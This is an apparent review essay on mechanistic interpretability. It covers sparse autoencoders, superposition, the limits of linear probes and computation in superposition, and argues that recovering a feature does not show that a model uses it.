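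Vompa also trained SAEs with different encoders on the language model Qwen3-4B and replaced the model's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions. A TopK SAE raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100, while an SAE using matching pursuit, a stronger encoder, raised it by only 0.041, although both explained 99.9% of the variance. If matching pursuit had found only things the model can't access, its reconstructions shouldn't have preserved the predictions better. But an SAE whose encoder used 16 steps of iterative hard thresholding raised the loss by 0.132, so more computation didn't always help.

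The difference in size also weakens the comparison between an SAE and an MLP layer. Each encoder row works like a neuron, but Bricken and colleagues' model had 512 MLP neurons, while their largest SAE had 131,072 atoms. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) points out that a layer computes only one weighted sum per neuron, so it probably does more than extract variables one at a time. An SAE may have too few steps to match the model while also having far more outputs than any layer.

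A variable can even affect the output without any neuron detecting it. In a one-layer transformer, the MLP activations pass through little more than linear maps on their way to the next-token scores. A linear map M turns Dz into the sum of the terms zᵢMDᵢ, so every active variable has its own effect, even if no neuron could detect that it was active. Access to a variable matters when later computation depends on it nonlinearly, for example by detecting that two variables are active together.

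### Represented but not readable

Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility, which researchers often treat as the same claim. Variables are linearly represented if the activation x is a sum of fixed directions weighted by the variables' values, x = Dz. They are linearly accessible if each variable also has a fixed vector w, called a probe, whose inner product with x is within a set error of the variable's value.

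*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also expects a model's features to be accessible from its activations, but it relies on compressed sensing for this. By that standard, a variable is accessible if any method can recover it. The "too strong" argument is about variables that some method can recover but no linear probe can.

A layer can have linear access to variables even when their directions are far from orthogonal, so high coherence alone doesn't rule out that access. Garg and colleagues construct a dictionary by adding the same large component to every atom, which makes any two atoms almost parallel. Each variable still has a good probe because the probes are nearly orthogonal to the shared component.

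The number of active variables, k, affects the required dimension d more than the total number of variables, n, does. For random atoms, the largest overlap between any two is roughly proportional to √(log n / d). In the worst case, the interference from all k active variables has the same sign, so the total is about k times as large. Keeping this total below a fixed error requires d to grow as k² log n. For nonlinear recovery, growth in proportion to k log(n/k) is enough.

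Garg and colleagues also prove that no choice of directions and probes can do much better than k² log n:

1. The table of scores WD has rank at most d.
2. A table with ones on the diagonal and such a low rank must have sizeable entries elsewhere. This is also true of every large enough part of the table, so some row must have at least 2k of them.
3. At least k of those entries have the same sign. When the k variables they belong to are active together, they push the score past the allowed error.

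This gives a lower bound of order k² log(n/k) / log k. Adding an offset and a ReLU doesn't help with variables that are either on or off, because neither operation ever reverses the order of two scores.

For a million variables with 100 active, the two formulas give about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear access. Both figures set unknown constants to 1, so they show how the requirements grow, not how wide a real layer must be. Rudelson's earlier bound, which has an explicit constant, gives about 12,500 dimensions for nonlinear recovery. Garg and colleagues' random construction would need about 2.2 million dimensions to keep every error below one half, which is enough to give each variable its own dimension. One step of their lower-bound proof requires about four million variables when 100 are active, but using that many raises the linear-access figure only to 23,000.

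All these figures cover every possible combination of 100 variables. Vompa proves that for a typical combination and a random dictionary, linear access needs only on the order of k log n dimensions. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, work out the constant when every active variable has strength 1. Interference in a score has a standard deviation of about √(k/d). The lowest of the k active scores falls below 1 by about √(2 ln k) standard deviations, and the highest of the n − k inactive scores rises above 0 by about √(2 ln(n − k)). A single cutoff can separate them if the two errors together are less than 1, so

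d > k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(n − k)))²

| How the variables are read | Which inputs | Dimensions for n = 1,000,000 and k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit | Every input | 920 with the constant set to 1, 12,500 by Rudelson's bound |
| One weighted sum and a cutoff | Every input | 20,000 with the constant set to 1 |
| Basis pursuit | Almost every input | About 1,800 |
| One weighted sum and a cutoff | Almost every input | About 6,900 |

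On typical inputs, linear reading needs about four times as many dimensions as basis pursuit, rather than twenty times as many. By the same formulas, in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, one layer can read about 36 active variables out of a million, and basis pursuit can recover about 128. The "too strong" argument applies only between those numbers, because one layer can find all the variables when fewer are active, and basis pursuit also fails when more are. The actual number of active variables is unknown, and these limits are only a rough guide because a real model's directions aren't random.

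A neuron that uses just one of the million variables has nearly the same problem. With 100 variables active in 2,304 dimensions, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.21, and an inactive variable scores above 0.5 on about 0.8% of inputs. But each variable is active on only 0.01% of inputs on average, so a cutoff of 0.5 would give about 80 false activations for every true one.

### What a layer can compute from superposition

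*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that the next layer may be unable to compute with a variable even when a cutoff on a probe's output separates the inputs where the variable is active from those where it is inactive. The two groups can lie so close together that an MLP can't produce a usable signal for whether two variables are both active. The next layer can compute such combinations if each probe's output stays close to 1 when its variable is active and close to 0 when it is inactive.

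Li and colleagues give the cost of doing both at once. Suppose a layer must detect every pair of active variables directly from the superposed activation, by adding the two scores and applying a cutoff. The sum of the two lowest active scores must then stay above the sum of the highest active score and the highest inactive one. This requires

d > k(3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(n − k)))²

or about 20,600 dimensions for a million variables with 100 active. That is three times what reading them separately requires. A linear classifier could therefore detect a variable accurately in activations from which one layer couldn't compute all its combinations.

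Hänni and colleagues also describe how a layer could compute many combinations with few neurons. Each neuron responds when at least two variables from its random subset are active. A later probe detects whether a particular pair is active by averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both variables. Each neuron also responds to other pairs, but averaging over many neurons mostly removes these errors. The remaining errors build up over successive layers, so the construction adds layers that correct them. With d neurons per layer, it can emulate a circuit of width about d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) notes that another construction, which applies a cutoff after every stage, reaches a width of almost d².

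Adler and Shavit (2024) give that construction in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* and prove that no construction can do much better. Networks that compute different sets of pairs must have different weights. Specifying one set of m pairs takes on the order of m log m bits, and a layer with w neurons has about w² weights, so it can compute at most on the order of w²/log w pairs. By contrast, the number of variables that w neurons can represent grows exponentially with w. For 512 neurons, the limit on computation is about 42,000 pairs with the constant set to 1. That is fewer than the number of atoms in Bricken and colleagues' largest dictionary, though the comparison is very rough because the constant is unknown.

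It is less clear whether training produces computation of this kind. Braun and colleagues trained a small network that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traces the network's success to an unintended effect of the architecture, which mixed other inputs into the target values. Without this mixing, the network did no better than one that computes only 50 of the functions.

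*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) changes the training loss to the fourth power of the error and argues that the network then does compute in superposition. The loss matters because ignoring half the functions leaves a few large errors, while superposition leaves many small ones. For example, an error of 1 on half the functions and none on the rest gives a lower average squared error than an error of 0.75 on all of them (0.5 against 0.56), but a higher average fourth power (0.5 against 0.32). Language models are trained with neither loss, so these networks don't show which solution a language model learns.

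### Readable variables in random networks

An untrained network can be used to test whether readability implies use, because it hasn't learned to use any features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. Automated tests rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. Features can therefore score highly on interpretability even when the model is untrained. Korznikov and colleagues' controls showed that this can also happen when the dictionary isn't fully trained.

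The text itself probably supplies much of the structure, because a random network still gives similar activations to similar inputs.

Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer with random weights can make even combinations of its input variables readable. If the inputs are separate on-off variables, few are active at a time, and the layer is wide enough, then for every pair of variables some probe on the layer's outputs detects whether both are active.

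This is because, when both variables are active, neurons whose weights for them have the same sign produce a higher output on average than neurons whose weights have opposite signs. With standard normal weights and no other variables active, the averages are 0.80 and 0.33. If only one of the two variables is active, both groups average 0.40. Subtracting the second group's average from the first's therefore gives a clear signal when both variables are active and roughly zero otherwise.

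A modest number of random neurons makes every pair readable. This is consistent with Adler and Shavit's limit, which applies when a network has to compute a particular set of pairs and pass them on in superposition. Selecting those pairs requires weights, and a random layer's weights aren't set to select any. An atom for "blue square" in an MLP's activations could likewise reflect a combination that happens to be readable there, even if the model never learned to compute it and no later layer uses it.

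### Atoms that match a variable but never activate

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026) is a small audit that compares the directions of SAE atoms with their effects on a network's output. Bal trained a toy network to compress 32 variables into 8 dimensions and rebuild them, and the network kept 22 of the variables. Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 atoms on the network's activations, matched each variable to the atom with the largest absolute cosine similarity, and counted a similarity of 0.90 or more as recovery. To test the atoms' effects, Bal presented each variable alone, removed the matched atom's contribution, and checked whether the network's output changed.

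In a poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched pairs (77%) were causally inert, meaning that the atom never activated when its variable was present. Only one of those 17 had reached the 0.90 needed to count as recovered, so the abstract overstates the result when it reports that up to 77% of recovered features were inert. In a more carefully controlled repeat, 3 of 18 recovered features were inert in the poor SAE (k = 13) and 2 of 22 in the good one (k = 4).

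All five of these cases have the same cause. The toy network stored some pairs of variables in opposite directions along one line. An atom for one variable then has a cosine similarity of almost −1 with the other, and because the matching rule takes the absolute value, the atom counts as a near-perfect match for both. But the atom can't activate for the opposite variable, because its coefficient can't be negative. The SAE may have had another atom for that variable that the rule didn't select.

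When Bal forced the coefficient of one of these atoms to be negative, the output for the opposite variable rose by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. An atom can therefore be used to steer a variable that it never detects.

Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 Small on 83 concepts, each defined by eight sentences about it and eight about other things. With the threshold for a match lowered to a cosine similarity of 0.5, seven concepts had a matching atom, and one of those atoms never activated. Removing an atom typically changed the model's scores for words related to its concept only 1.6 times as much as its scores for words related to the other concepts. This estimate comes from seven cases and has a 95% interval from 0.05 to 5.3, so there could be almost no specific effect or a fairly strong one.

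An atom that never activates shows that the SAE failed to detect a variable. It doesn't show whether the model uses that variable, which may affect later layers even if no atom responds to it.

### Which level of detail the model uses

If an SAE found the model's own units, a larger SAE should add missing units and keep the old ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this by moving atoms from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some atoms improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been incomplete. Others could only replace atoms the smaller SAE already had, because they covered similar information.

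They then trained an SAE on the atoms of another SAE, treating each atom as an activation to decompose. The second SAE split an atom for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Atoms in a large dictionary are therefore often not basic units, and there may be no dictionary size that gives the true list. This problem is separate from the disagreement between training runs, because it would remain even if every run of a given size agreed.

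But splitting an atom into parts doesn't show that the model uses the parts. A model could use "scientist" to predict one word and "Einstein" to recall a date of birth. For a linear map, the effect of the Einstein atom is always the sum of the effects of its parts, so only nonlinear computation can treat the combination differently. One could test for this by adding the parts to an activation separately and then together. If some later neurons respond only to the full combination, at least those neurons treat Einstein as more than a list of attributes.

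### One direction per variable

All these tests look for the right set of directions, but some variables may need more than one direction. The best-known example is the circle of weekdays that Engels, Michaud and colleagues found. They also edited the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models solved problems such as which day comes two days after Monday. The edits changed the answers as expected, which is evidence that the models use the circle. The circular shape alone couldn't show this.

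Vompa replies that the set of all weekdays may form a curved shape, but each day is still a single point that a linear probe can separate from the others. This is true for seven evenly spaced points on a circle. A probe along Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday and 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, so a cutoff of 0.8 separates Monday from every other day.

The reply works as long as only one day is active. If Monday and Wednesday are both active at strength 1, their sum points exactly in Tuesday's direction with a length of 1.25, so both the probe and the sparsest code would give Tuesday alone.

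Even when only one day is active at a time, seven atoms may be a poor description of how the model computes. Moving forward two days rotates the plane by about 103 degrees, whatever the starting day. With seven separate atoms, the same computation looks like seven unrelated rules. If later layers rotate the plane, the variable they use is the position on the circle.

Identifiability theorems can't show whether the model uses the recovered variables. If each activation represents one weekday, the activations lie on seven different lines, one per day, so with seven atoms and k = 1 the data determine the dictionary completely. Every training run could find those seven atoms even if the model used the plane containing the lines instead.

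### Neurons as the units

Cammarata, and Shone and Dunlap, would avoid much of this by going back to neurons. It is easier to show that the model uses neurons, because nobody has to infer their values. The model computes them, and fixed weights carry them to later layers.

Their estimates are also evidence against one theory of how models compute. In Hänni and colleagues' construction, each neuron responds to pairs from a random subset of variables, so nearly every neuron would mix unrelated variables. If most neurons have one main function, as Cammarata estimates for one model, that model's MLP layers mostly don't compute this way.

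Shone and Dunlap's finding is weaker evidence for this, because it concerns unrelated concepts that a neuron contributes at the same time. If a neuron served two unrelated concepts, each present in 1% of the text, they would coincide by chance in only 0.01% of it. The neuron would therefore rarely contribute both at once, even though it has two functions.

Bricken and colleagues gave a reason to expect mixed neurons even without superposition. In their example, the next word is equally likely to be A, B, C or D, and a single on-off neuron carries all the information about which it will be. If the neuron is active only for A, the average prediction loss is 0.82. If it is active for both A and B, the loss is 0.69, so training favours the mixed neuron.

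The pressure depends on how scarce neurons are. With two neurons, one can respond to A and B and the other to A and C, which identifies all four words and brings the loss to zero. Two neurons that detect only A and only B would not distinguish C from D, leaving a loss of 0.35. With three neurons, detecting one word each also brings the loss to zero. Large models have many neurons, but they also have far more to predict, so the example doesn't show which case applies to them.

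A neuron with a clear function may still matter little to the model. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing a single neuron specialised for one kind of context raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model probably spreads the same information over many neurons. If so, the useful unit is a group of neurons, and finding the group is again a problem of finding directions.

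### Why no recovery theorem can establish use

If a trained model uses a variable for French, we can replace the layers after the one under study with layers that ignore the direction for French. The new model doesn't use the variable, but the activations at the layer under study stay the same. So do the sparsest codes, the coherence of the dictionary and the result of every SAE training run that uses only those activations. A recovery theorem depends only on the activations and on assumptions about how they arose, so its conclusion is the same for both models.

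Results about what a layer is able to read can rule out some kinds of use. If interference hides a variable from every weighted sum, no single neuron in the next layer can detect it reliably. But these results can't show that any layer actually reads the variables it could read.

Showing that the model uses a variable requires an intervention, and how well the intervention works can depend on recovery. Suppose two atoms, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), are both active at strength 1, so the activation is (1.8, 0.6). A common way to remove the first variable is to delete everything along its direction. This leaves (0, 0.6), which has also lost most of the second variable. Subtracting only the first atom's contribution leaves (0.8, 0.6), which is the second variable intact. Subtraction is therefore the better test of whether the model uses the first variable, but it works only if both the dictionary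 and the code are correct.
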